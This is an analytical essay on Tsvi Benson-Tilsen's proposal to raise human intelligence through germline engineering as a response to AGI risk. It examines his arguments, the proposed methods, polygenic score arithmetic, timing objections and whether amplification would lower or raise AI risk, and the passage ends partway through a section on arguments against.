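# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's case for strong human intelligence amplification, and its risks

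## The proposal: why create people more intelligent than anyone alive

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) is any method of making living people more intelligent, or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who writes on the forum LessWrong as TsviBT, has argued since 2024 that humanity needs a very strong form of it, because he thinks people as they are cannot make advanced artificial intelligence safe. He favours germline engineering, in which parents would have children whose genomes carry many variants associated with high intelligence.

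Benson-Tilsen came to this proposal from AI research. He took a mathematics degree at the University of Chicago, began a doctorate at Berkeley, and joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2017, according to his Foresight Institute profile, *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. Mother Jones (2026) reported that after seven years there, he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that he doubts anybody is. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which publicly advocates germline engineering and tries to speed up the science. He names Rachel Reid as his cofounder on the project's Manifund fundraising page, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*.

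In October 2024, Benson-Tilsen stated the goal and surveyed ways of reaching it in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (March 2025) covers the biology at book length. Several people had asked him whether smarter people might build dangerous AI faster. In response, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) gives reasons to expect that amplification would reduce the risk, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026) collects reasons to fear that it would increase the risk.

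Part 1 stayed on his own blog. When a commenter under part 2 asked him to post part 1 on LessWrong, he replied that he still did not feel like it and did not know why. He had written it under heavy time pressure during Inkhaven, a writing residency, and meant to publish fuller reasoning later. In *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (December 2025), he also hoped to write an article evaluating the arguments on both sides. Neither that article nor a third part seems to have appeared, so he has published lists of reasons for and against, but not his weighing of them. In April 2026, in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, he wrote that the two essays "leave a lot of work to be done".

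### The argument and its assumptions

In the comments under the December 2025 post, Benson-Tilsen defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as general intelligence "smarter than humans in every way", including in scientific and technological creativity. Alignment is the work of making such a system's goals compatible with what humans value. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and he is concerned mainly with the risk from AGI.

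Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence broadly in part 2, as the ability to solve any problem where the limiting factor is thinking rather than strength or money. This includes mathematics and engineering, but also judgement, wisdom, memory, creativity and political charisma. He leaves out kindness, conscientiousness and emotional regulation. In practice, though, he means IQ, because a trait that nobody can measure is hard to increase. He admits that raising only what is easy to measure could distort things.

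His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If anyone builds AGI before somebody has solved alignment, everyone dies.
2. Solving alignment requires philosophical ideas that the present population cannot reach in the time available, which he puts at some decades.
3. The abilities that produce such ideas depend on the brain, and people with much better brains could reach them.
4. Humanity should therefore create many such people, and hold off AGI until they can do the work.

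In 2024 he called this "the only way forward for humanity" in the *Overview*. He states the need for delay most plainly on the Manifund page, where he describes postponing AGI as the only hope and amplification as a way to use the time.

*TsviBT's Shortform* (2024), a running page of brief notes, gives part of Benson-Tilsen's reason for thinking that AI, though a branch of engineering, calls for philosophy. He thinks the alignment field never understood reflective stability, which is roughly the question of what stays fixed in a mind as it changes itself. He argues that a highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge, that this source involves deep change, and that deep change implies strong goal-seeking forces acting on everything in the mind. A designer who wants a property such as concern for human beings to survive this process has to know what kind of property can survive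 it. He does not expect trial and error to supply the answer, because in his view the first failure with a real AGI kills everyone. This is the reasoning behind the claim in part 1 that humanity is short of ideas and that ideas take brainpower.

Benson-Tilsen writes in part 1 that he believes amplification helps partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky says so. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has long warned that AGI would be lethal, has proposed that humanity delay AGI and have much smarter people solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen adds that almost everyone whose judgement he somewhat trusts on the subject is in favour. This explains how he came to the view, but gives readers who don't already trust the same people little reason to share it.

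In part 2 he sets out as assumptions, without arguing for them, much of what the case rests on:

- AGI kills everyone unless alignment has been solved, and alignment is extremely difficult.
- People will keep pursuing AGI unless their reasons for doing so disappear or very strong reasons against it arise.
- AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within ten years, and a substantial chance of taking many decades.
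- Avoiding unaligned AGI is the top strategic priority.
- Capabilities research, meaning research that adds to humanity's ability to build AGI, is always bad, because it brings AGI closer.

He also assumes that IQ matters a good deal for solving problems, that someone can find a way to raise it, and that the method will be available to everyone.

Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. A commenter on the December 2025 post suggested that AGI within two decades would transform medicine and leave little for genetic engineering to do. Benson-Tilsen answered that actual AGI would quite likely kill everyone soon after arriving, but granted that for somebody who doubts this, AGI might well make present work on reproductive genetics obsolete. A reader of *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that an enhanced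 child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years.

A commenter under part 2 questioned whether intelligence is what humanity lacks. Assuming his own IQ was 145, he estimated that about 11 million people score higher and that nearly all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, do not work on the risk from AI. Another commenter pointed out that this figure assumed a worldwide mean IQ of 100, and the revised estimates are 6 or 7 million. If so many clever people neglect the problem, good strategic judgement may have little to do with IQ. Benson-Tilsen called it a good question and said he was still thinking it through. He guessed that amplification would still be very valuable, but that influencing other traits and improving the culture in which enhanced children grow up would also matter a great deal.

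The argument also assumes that the missing ideas must come from people. In the *Overview*'s list of rejected alternatives, his whole entry on large language models is the word "no". In a 2026 reply under the grant-round post, he said he was open in principle to using AI systems to augment human abilities, but that it would face a high burden of proof. These remarks do little to support the assumption. Someone who expects AI systems to supply the missing ideas can agree that present humans will not solve alignment and still see no need for enhanced ones.

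In the same 2026 exchange, Benson-Tilsen said that more brainpower would give humanity a relatively better chance at alignment, "though maybe not a high chance". This is a much weaker claim than saying that people with better brains could solve the problem.

### Seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* sets the target at 7 standard deviations (SD) above mean intelligence. A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread in a population and equals 15 points on IQ scales, so 7 SD corresponds to an IQ of 205. Ordinary tests cannot measure anything that high, so the number is better read as a description of how rare such intelligence would be.

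The rarity comes from the normal curve, whose tail thins faster the further out it goes. About 1 person in 44 lies more than 2 SD above the mean, 1 in 740 above 3, and 1 in 32,000 above 4. Above 6 SD the share is about 1 in a billion, and above 7 about 1 in 780 billion. Among 8 billion people, one would expect about eight above 6 SD and probably none above 7 (the expected number is 0.01).

The target seems to be based on the idea that if alignment is too hard for everyone alive, humanity needs people of a kind that doesn't yet exist, and 7 SD is the first whole number at which the curve predicts no such people. But the calculation provides no evidence about how hard alignment is. Solving it might take only 5 SD with better training, or it might be beyond any human level of intelligence.

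He stops at 7 because altering the process that creates humans carries many risks, and going further would add to them needlessly. Rafe Kennedy, who gave the project $7,000, sees a drawback in stopping there. In a comment on Manifund, he wrote that most people interested in germline engineering want to create only people slightly smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He thinks that limit is wise, because genetic predictions probably fail at extremes and a child could suffer as a result. But he also suspects that people recognise the danger of AI unprompted only above some level of intelligence, which may be higher than that limit. He guesses that the mathematician John von Neumann had more raw intelligence than the founders of the AI-risk field, but might still have done capabilities research.

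By 2026 Benson-Tilsen had lowered his threshold for strong amplification. In part 2 he counts a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points (2 to 3.3 SD) as strong, and he describes this as going from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. In the grant-round post he writes of letting people be "geniuses or world-class geniuses if they so choose".

The 2026 definition sets a gain of 50 points rather than a fixed level such as 7 SD, so where a person ends up depends on where they would have started. A child who would have been average reaches 150, and if the whole world followed the standard curve, about 3.5 million people would already be at or above that level. To reach 7 SD with the same gain, a child would have to start at about 3.7 SD, which is rarer than 1 in 8,000. Most enhanced people would therefore resemble gifted people who already exist, and the claim that they could think what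 nobody alive can think would hold only for the few at the top. The lower figure may be the realistic one, since his 2024 estimate of what germline engineering could achieve with existing genetic predictors was also about 50 points.

### Would a smaller gain do?

One commenter under the 2024 post thought 7 SD was unnecessary as an engineering goal. The commenter argued that if average IQ rose by 2 SD, many more intelligent people would work on intelligence enhancement and find the next step themselves.

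Benson-Tilsen agreed in a literal sense that nobody needs a single method that adds 7 SD. But he objected that most of the easy interventions, such as eliminating lead poisoning, take about a generation to work, and he thought humanity had somewhere between zero and three generations before AGI killed everyone. Even an adult who became 2 SD smarter overnight would need perhaps ten years to master a new field. He says in the FAQ at the end of the *Overview* that getting rid of lead should be a priority regardless, but that it would do little for humanity's maximum intelligence. He dismisses nootropics, brain training and good sleep as "weaksauce".

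He has since given two further reasons for aiming high. He thinks the benefit to the world grows faster than IQ does, so going from 130 to 160 is worth much more than going from 100 to 130. He also thinks the hard part is finding any intervention that truly raises general intelligence, and that whoever has found one can probably develop it into a strong method. He compares weak and strong amplification by their effect on the number of people at or above IQ 160. That number would rise by a factor of about 1.6 if a tenth of the population, chosen at random, gained half an SD, but by a factor of about 50 if only a hundredth gained 3 SD.

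The same arithmetic at his original bar of 7 SD gives a starker contrast, assuming 8 billion people and an equal effect on everyone treated:

| Gain | Who receives it | Expected number of people above 7 SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0.01 |
| 0.5 SD | A random 10% | 0.04 |
| 2 SD | Everyone | About 2,300 |
| 3 SD | A random 1% | About 2,500 |

A weak method would produce no one at the highest levels of intelligence, even with hundreds of millions of users. The commenter's 2 SD gain would produce such people, but only if the method reached all of humanity. Nor is 2 SD a modest gain, since it is at the bottom of the range that Benson-Tilsen himself called strong in 2026. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast a method could spread.

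Small gains may still be worthwhile. Another commenter, under part 2, argued that humans are barely past the minimum intelligence for having technology at all, so even an average gain of 20 or 30 IQ points might make a significant difference to problems like alignment. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a weak method would be very welcome, and that a visible success could draw money and talent towards stronger ones.

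### One genius or many

Another commenter on the 2024 post questioned whether Benson-Tilsen needs so many people, suggesting that one person with his outlook and an ability of 7 SD would probably be enough if AGI is as far off as he thinks. The commenter compared this person to Einstein, who by the commenter's estimate reached general relativity about three times faster than the rest of physics would have. A large project would not have helped, because few physicists could follow the theory even after he had published it. The commenter also expected returns to rise steeply from about 6.3 SD, because people at that level could build an accurate model of their own thinking, see which steps had been useful, retrain themselves, and then apply the method to itself.

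Benson-Tilsen thought the effect was real but weaker than that, because one person has a skull of fixed size, one thread of attention and one pair of hands. Reprogramming one's own mind is also hard, and the benefits do not pass easily to other people. He saw no special transition near 6.3 SD, and the commenter conceded that the figure came from eyeballing a few famous cases. Neither side had much evidence. Benson-Tilsen did not think humanity was even close to solving alignment, so he wanted "lots of lottery tickets", along with the kind of power that the Manhattan Project got from having many geniuses in one place.

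His other reason is ethical. He wrote that coercion is bad, and that a supergenius left free to choose might not want to work on whatever is strategically important. Considerably more enhanced people would therefore be needed. On Manifund he remarked that ten geniuses in a basement could, in principle, solve alignment well enough to end the immediate danger. If one enhanced person in fifty chose that work, it would take 500 to get those ten, and the record of today's most intelligent people suggests that one in fifty may be too high.

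## The methods, and whether they could work in time

Anyone who plans to raise human intelligence has to explain why evolution has not already done so. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* discusses this problem as Algernon's law, named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain but did not, the change is neutral or harmful for reproductive fitness. So if intelligence in itself helps people leave descendants, anything that raises it must either reduce fitness in some other way or be a change that evolution could not have made.

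He sees several ways around the law:

- People can apply stronger selection than evolution did.
- Evolution may have selected against intelligence above some level, perhaps recently.
- Engineers may think of better designs, and they have resources that evolution lacked, such as wires, radios and electric power.
- Some old costs hardly matter now. A brain that burns more energy is little burden to somebody with plenty to eat.
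- People may be willing to trade some reproductive fitness for intelligence.

His own plan depends mostly on stronger selection. Thousands of genetic variants each shift intelligence by a fraction of an IQ point, so natural selection acts on them only weakly. Many favourable variants are therefore common but not universal, and nobody has inherited close to all of them. The law is still a reason to worry about side effects, since a variant that raises intelligence may worsen something else that parents care about.

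### The methods he thinks less promising

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between working out from scratch what a brain needs and copying nature, which means studying the billions of people alive to see what the most intelligent have in common. His summary table gives figures for each method, but he says he made them up, so the comparison depends on the obstacles he describes.

Brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain, simulating it on a computer and then improving the software. Neuroscientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in under a second, but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds, and Benson-Tilsen thinks these slow processes are essential. He also considers this method especially dangerous, because a partial success could be a major step towards AGI that isn't limited by the size of a skull, and because the simulated mind might have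 different values from the original.

Editing the genes of adult brain cells would use the same genetic knowledge as germline engineering. But delivering an editor throughout the brain is hard, editors damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is 2 or 3 standard deviations. Another idea is to treat adults with signalling molecules that switch on whole networks of genes, perhaps restoring a child's capacity to learn. He says he has not studied this enough to know whether it makes sense. Nobody knows what harm it might do, and an adult brain may have permanently lost the long-range connections needed.

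Benson-Tilsen proposes using electrodes to add long-range communication, which could join distant areas of one brain, the brains of two people, or a brain and neurons growing in a dish. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that such communication matters a great deal for thought. But current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, and current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections. He thinks a major effect within one brain would probably take more than a million. Linking two people might need only about a hundredth as many, so he thinks it is worth trying, but he is unsure that it would make anyone much better at philosophy.

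Surgeons might instead transplant 100 million or more lab-grown neurons. The operation would be risky, nobody can yet grow neurons of high quality, and the new cells might not connect usefully with the old ones. They would also add little if communication, rather than the number of neurons, limits thought.

Tools for thought, such as mathematical proof, the printing press and the search engine, have clearly worked in the past. The difficulty, according to Benson-Tilsen, is that human thinking is invisible and not well understood. Philosophers cannot show each other a bad habit of mind and debug it together, as programmers can with a faulty program.

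### Germline engineering

Of germline engineering he writes, "This is the way that will work." The baby would grow from a cell with a chosen genome, and he divides the job into four tasks:

1. Know what genome would tend to produce a genius. He considers this solved well enough.
2. Make a cell with such a genome. He thinks this is probably not that hard.
3. Know what epigenomic state a sperm, egg or fertilised egg needs for healthy development. Scientists understand this only partly.
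4. Give the cell that state. This is also unsolved, and he calls it the main bottleneck.

He lists three ways of making the genome. Researchers could edit stem cells repeatedly with CRISPR, a tool that changes DNA at chosen places. They could select individual chromosomes with good variants and combine them in one cell. Or they could use iterated meiotic selection, which amounts to selective breeding in a dish. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number to make eggs and sperm. If researchers could induce it in cells that keep growing in culture, they could pick the resulting cells with the best genomes, fuse them, and repeat, without anyone being born between rounds. He very roughly estimates that this method would cost $100,000 and take a few months per genome.

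The epigenome consists of chemical marks and packaging that control which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm carry a special pattern of marks that an embryo needs, and an ordinary stem cell lacks it. Cloning shows what can happen when the pattern is wrong. In comments under his mid-2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics (technology for making genomic choices about future children), Benson-Tilsen says that pet cloners, especially in the early days, have made hundreds of embryos, most of which failed to grow or implant, and that many of the animals born had terrible defects.

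The most direct solution would be in vitro gametogenesis, growing eggs or sperm from stem cells so that they acquire the right marks as they develop. According to Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*, the first reliable protocols for turning human stem cells into cells resembling the precursors of eggs and sperm appeared in 2015. Landecker and Clark (2026), in *Considerations for the future of in vitro gametogenesis in fertility care*, judge that the technique is not yet feasible for human reproduction and still faces substantial hurdles. George Church's laboratory at Harvard has reproduced part of meiosis in cultured cells. But Merrick Pierson Smela, the study's first author, says in the Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish* that making eggs and sperm requires taking cells all the way through the meiotic divisions. Iterated meiotic selection would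 also require cells to complete these divisions.

As a shortcut, Benson-Tilsen also suggests building the genome from chromosomes taken from natural eggs, sperm or fertilised eggs, since these already carry the right marks.

A presenter on KQED, a San Francisco public radio station, cited a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found a handful of Bay Area startups trying to edit embryos directly, although modifying an embryo to produce a baby is illegal in the United States and many other countries. Benson-Tilsen is more interested in selection than in editing, and does not know whether bans on editing would extend to selection. Undark (2026) reported from a gathering convened by his Berkeley Genomics Project, where participants were interested in modifying embryos to prevent disease and to make people smarter.

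### What the genetic predictors can deliver

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. In 2024 Benson-Tilsen relied on a score that explained about 12% of the variance in IQ. The correlation between score and trait is the square root of that share, about 0.35. If the effects add up, raising a child's score by 10 standard deviations (SD) should raise IQ by about 3.5 SD, or 52 points. He rounds this down to 50.

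Choosing among embryos falls far short of this. In the existing procedure, as Gwern describes it in *Embryo selection*, a clinic ranks one couple's embryos by their scores and implants the highest first. Siblings vary less than the population does, so the best of ten embryos would score only about 1.1 SD above the parents' average. If the score's correlation with IQ is 0.35, that is a gain of roughly 6 IQ points, and the best of a thousand would gain only 12. Benson-Tilsen therefore wants methods that repeat the selection many times.

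Reaching the target of 7 SD would take about 20 SD of selection if the parents were average. In the comments under the *FAQ*, he gives a lower aim: letting parents who want it have a child with an expected IQ of about 175, or 5 SD. The table shows how much selection each goal requires for average parents, using scores of different quality.

| Expected IQ of the child | Score explains 8% of variance | 12% | 20% |
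|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 11.8 SD | 9.6 SD | 7.5 SD |
| 175 | 17.7 SD | 14.4 SD | 11.2 SD |
| 205 | 24.7 SD | 20.2 SD | 15.7 SD |

The genome contains enough variation for changes of this size. Suppose 1,000 variants had equal effects and each favourable version had a frequency of one half. An average person would carry 1,000 of the 2,000 possible favourable copies. Scoring 10 SD above average would take about 1,224 copies, and scoring 20 SD above average would take about 1,447.

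Whether the effects would keep adding up is much less certain. Benson-Tilsen cites *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, and says it shows no visible departure from a straight line up to about 2 SD on the trait. According to a commenter's AI-generated summary of the paper, rare variants with large effects dominate beyond that range. Another commenter objected that the evidence covers only small, local genetic effects, and that nobody can assume they stay additive and free of side effects when combined.

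Benson-Tilsen has an argument for going further, though he calls his thinking on it unfinished. One-in-a-million geniuses exist, and he thinks it would be odd if genetic effects stopped adding up at 2 or 3 SD while environmental ones continued to. But this argument relies on people who have reached very high intelligence without having extreme genetic scores. Among 8 billion people, the highest score would be a little above 6 SD. A person with an IQ of 152 today has, on average, a score only about 1.2 SD above the mean, and owes the rest to luck, environment and genes that the score misses. An engineered child with the same expected IQ would have a score of 10 SD, which no one has ever had. Even the 50-point estimate is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the data. He seems to recognise the problem, because *Some reprogenetics related projects you could help with* includes the question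 of whether such changes can have large effects.

Scores may also overstate the effect of genes. A child with a high score usually has parents with high scores, who may provide a more stimulating home, and people tend to marry others like themselves. Changing an embryo's genome would not change the home. Comparing siblings removes most of this distortion, and Benson-Tilsen says researchers have validated scores for IQ this way. He also cites a paper by Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, whose title includes the phrase "direct, reliable, and portable genetic effects". If a fifth of the correlation came from families rather than the child's own genes, the useful share of variance would fall from 12% to about 8%, and 10 SD of selection would yield 42 IQ points instead of 52.

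Strong selection would enlarge side effects too. A trait that correlated with the score at only 0.03 would shift by 0.3 SD in a child whose score was 10 SD above average. In the comments under *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen says that people with high IQs tend to have less mental illness, though autism is a slight exception. He suggests that parents could select against such risks at the same time.

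### Money and development time

In late 2025 Benson-Tilsen wrote in *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* that sequencing, genetics and reproductive technology are large fields which his group cannot expect to speed up. He thinks the steps between current technology and strong germline engineering are neglected because they are speculative and academics are under pressure to avoid controversy. Congress also bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, as STAT noted when it reported a $4 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy for in vitro gametogenesis in human cells.

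Benson-Tilsen wrote under the *Overview* that parents might be able to give their children very high expected intelligence within several years, rather than several decades, if the field had something like a billion dollars and many good researchers. Far less money is available. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 through a round on human self-enhancement, with Benson-Tilsen as one of its recommenders. He says on his Manifund page that strong germline engineering is unlikely to prove infeasible within 5 to 20 years, because the core technologies do not look extremely difficult and there is more than one route. This is a judgement about stem cell biology, and he is a mathematician who has studied the field for a few years. The main reason to doubt it is that the epigenomic step is unsolved.

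### The timing objection

Even if the technology existed now, the children would have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for this, because John von Neumann began making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. He concedes in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years.

Many forecasters expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update's contributors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, when a child conceived today would still be a baby.

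Benson-Tilsen's first reply is that forecasts putting more than 80% on AGI within 15 years are overconfident. He thinks AI systems get most of their abilities by copying what humans have already worked out. They need far more examples than people do to learn something, and they are worse at coming up with good new concepts. He also doubts that AI does much to speed up the most important AI research, because writing code is not what holds that research back.

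Later events have weakened this reply. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient algebraic computation, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so there was no human proof to copy. Benson-Tilsen had already told a commenter that he had never expressed much scepticism about AI proving theorems, and a system might find a proof by recombining known techniques. But solving hard open problems often takes new ideas, and the results make it harder to argue that AI systems have few of their own. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, which also counts against his view of AI in AI research.

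People who expect AGI soon often suggest working on adults instead, because adults can consent and don't need time to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project for adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. Without one, he doubts that working on adults would be faster. Geneticists already have data from a vast number of people, whereas a researcher who tries a new treatment on one adult may wait a year for a single data point. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it makes a human better at philosophy. He therefore expects a long series of costly experiments, perhaps lasting decades.

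He also hopes a credible plan for amplification would slow AGI down before any enhanced child had grown up. He argues in part 1 that people justify building AGI by the cures and wealth it would bring, and that a generation of geniuses could bring these without the same danger. A commenter on *New cause area* replied that developers build AGI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper and more controllable than clever people. Benson-Tilsen answered that the promise of cures still matters to the public when it considers a ban. He presumes the effect is not very large, since many developers want money, power or status. The effect would also depend on the public believing in a technology that does not yet work.

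### What ten years would be worth

His best reply does not depend on AGI being far away. Suppose amplification would end the danger in 50 years, and extra effort could shorten that to 40. The effort makes a difference only if AGI would have come between years 40 and 50, so it reduces the risk by the probability of AGI coming in that decade.

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, that probability is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts.

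| Yearly chance of AGI | Median arrival | Risk averted by success in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 years | Less than 0.0001 percentage points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0 |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 7.8 |

Benson-Tilsen gives the 5% and 10% cases in the *FAQ* and calls 10% a year extremely aggressive. The AI Futures Project's forecast is even more aggressive, and at 30% a year the benefit practically disappears. But few people are certain of a constant 30%. Someone might give that forecast a probability of 80% and give the other 20% to AGI being hard to build, with only a 2% chance of arriving each year. Their median time to AGI is still under three years, but the ten-year gain averts 1.6 percentage points of risk. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the possibility that the usual forecasts are badly wrong. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously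 Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a related distinction between how likely a scenario is and how much a given effort would achieve in it.

An earlier post, *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), contains a more detailed model. It assumes that enhanced people contribute nothing for 20 years, then work through ten successive stages of research that take an average of two years each. On average, alignment would be solved 40 years after the technology arrives, or in 2073 if it arrived in 2033. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, having the technology in 10 years rather than 20 lowers the risk that AGI arrives before alignment is solved by 3.2 percentage points.

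These figures are upper limits. The model assumes that the enhanced people succeed and that AGI is otherwise certain to bring ruin, and Benson-Tilsen says readers should reduce the results accordingly. If the plan had a one-in-four chance of working, the 5.2 points in the table would become 1.3. A ban on AGI would raise the figures, because it would delay AGI's likely arrival into the decades when enhanced people could help. He notes that, with a single long-term solution, having it a year sooner helps as much as extending the pause by a year.

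### Could AI do the research?

A commenter on the *Overview* was surprised that the list of methods did not include handing the problem to a sufficiently advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that AI might help with parts of the research, but that humanity probably does not need its help and should start now. He also accused the commenter of looking for a way to avoid hard work. The commenter answered that AI would speed up the same hard work, and that it would be largely clear within a few years whether AI-assisted science was effective.

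Current AI systems are well suited to the mathematical projects on Benson-Tilsen's list, such as planning which cell lines to combine, keep or discard during repeated selection. On the epigenomic problem, even a good hypothesis must be tested in living cells and then in animals. AI can suggest better experiments and reduce the number of failures, but the children would still take just as long to grow up. If the research took ten years and the children needed another 18, doubling the speed of the research would shorten the wait from 28 years to 23.

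Adult methods could gain more from AI, since most of their delay is research time, but they would still need slow trials in people. An AI system able to do most of this biology without human help might be close to the AGI that Benson-Tilsen wants to postpone.

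## Whether more intelligence would lower or raise the risk from AI

Even if amplification worked in time, it could still raise the risk from AI, because enhanced people could build AGI as well as study how to make it safe. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen proposes listing the processes that affect the risk and estimating how much amplification would speed up or slow down each one. As a first approximation, amplification is good if it speeds up processes that reduce the risk, such as alignment research and regulation, more than processes that increase it, such as capabilities research.

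Benson-Tilsen assumes that amplification will be open to everyone, so defenders of the plan can't suppose that only alignment researchers will get smarter. Reserving amplification for people of good character seems to him largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

### The case that it would help

Benson-Tilsen's quickest argument, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is what he calls a three-line proof, though he adds that it isn't really a proof:

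1. Making humanity less intelligent would not lower existential risk.
2. It is implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the best one for existential risk.
3. Raising intelligence would therefore probably lower the risk.

The argument comes from *The Reversal Test*, in which Bostrom and Ord (2006) sought a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower human intelligence must believe that its present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few possible levels can be local optima, so Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on that person.

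Bostrom and Ord accept that opponents can sometimes meet this burden. They note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. A gain of 30 to 50 IQ points is a large change. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test needs modifying and is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think.

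Benson-Tilsen also applies the test to a narrower question than Bostrom and Ord, who asked whether enhancement would have good consequences overall. Hardly anyone thinks the world would be better overall if people were less intelligent. But lower intelligence could reduce existential risk from AGI, since a species that isn't clever enough to build AGI cannot die from it. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe cannot foresee literature or science, and it would not have foreseen AGI either.

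A stronger argument in part 1 is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, an AI that wreaks havoc is much easier to make than one that benefits humanity. The difference is greatest when the first attempt must succeed. People trying to build AGI can replace some of the thinking with experiments and learn from many failures, but those trying to build a safe AGI have to work out the answer beforehand because they cannot learn from a fatal mistake. Benson-Tilsen concludes that a greater supply of difficult new ideas would help good projects more than bad ones.

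This argument has substance because it gives a reason why added intelligence should affect alignment research and AGI research differently. But it also implies that alignment is further from being solved than AGI is from being built. If alignment needs ten times as many ideas as AGI does, doubling the supply of ideas brings both closer, but AGI still comes first.

Benson-Tilsen's arguments about abundance are closer to intuitions. He expects prosperity to weaken the motive for building AGI and to make society healthier, with more capacity to monitor AI research and negotiate treaties. As evidence, he cites the centuries-long trend towards better health, less war and more liberty, which may be due to material abundance. But the same growth in abundance also produced the wealth and technology that now go into AI research. He also suspects that school and bullying traumatise some clever children,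 who later turn to AI because it is something powerful they can do alone and without permission. With more peers, they might prefer doing science together. He does not know whether such trauma explains 4% or 40% of cases, and calls part of the idea quite speculative.

He also expects smarter researchers to recognise the danger. Someone who understands exponential growth well is afraid of a pandemic after the first thousand cases, and he thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI researcher would similarly be afraid of AGI. Very clever people can deceive themselves, but he thinks they find it harder when a danger seems concrete and near. Even researchers who missed the danger might become discouraged. An AI researcher can now dismiss critics as people who don't understand the technology, but that would be harder if many obviously more intelligent and better informed people agreed that nobody should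 build AGI. He calls this "Proof by Intimidation".

Recent experience does little to support this hope. Benson-Tilsen observes in part 2 that people keep going into capabilities research despite hearing many warnings. A commenter under his late-2025 post *The problem of graceful deference* suggested that a main effect of Yudkowsky's work had been to draw young people into AI. Benson-Tilsen thought this plausible, but doubted that anyone could have predicted it in 2006 or 2010. His hope may still be justified for people much more intelligent than today's researchers, but nobody has observed such people.

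Benson-Tilsen says that all his arguments come from one intuition, that empowering people is good. He grants that empowered people can do harm, but replies that preventing the harm takes brainpower too. If society directs clever people into building AGI, for example, somebody has to work out how to change that. He doubts that some critics are sincere, because people who really thought society turned intelligence to bad ends should be spending all their time on fixing it. But critics may think that society should fix this before anyone amplifies intelligence.

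### The appeal to Yudkowsky

In part 1, Benson-Tilsen calls Yudkowsky the best thinker on strategy for reducing the risk from AGI and says openly that he partly relies on Yudkowsky's opinion. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he says he wishes he had told people in 2016 that he was working on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky was. He is open about his deference because he thinks that unacknowledged deference led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI.

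In the comments, Wei Dai, who had argued against some of Yudkowsky's decisions at the time, listed what he saw as serious strategic mistakes. In Dai's view, Yudkowsky had aimed to win through technology without worrying enough that this would inspire others to try the same, and had thought a small team could win the race while being careful about safety. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people had deferred too much, but still considered Yudkowsky the best strategist.

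If Dai is right, Yudkowsky's support for amplification should count for less, because he had already misjudged how an effort to make AI safe could encourage people to build it, and amplification carries a similar danger.

### Red research and Blue research

Part 2 gives reasons to fear amplification, but Benson-Tilsen warns that he thinks many of them are untrue, misrepresented or wrongly emphasised as written. He was looking for anything that could hypothetically change his mind, and says some of what he found gives him "some real pause".

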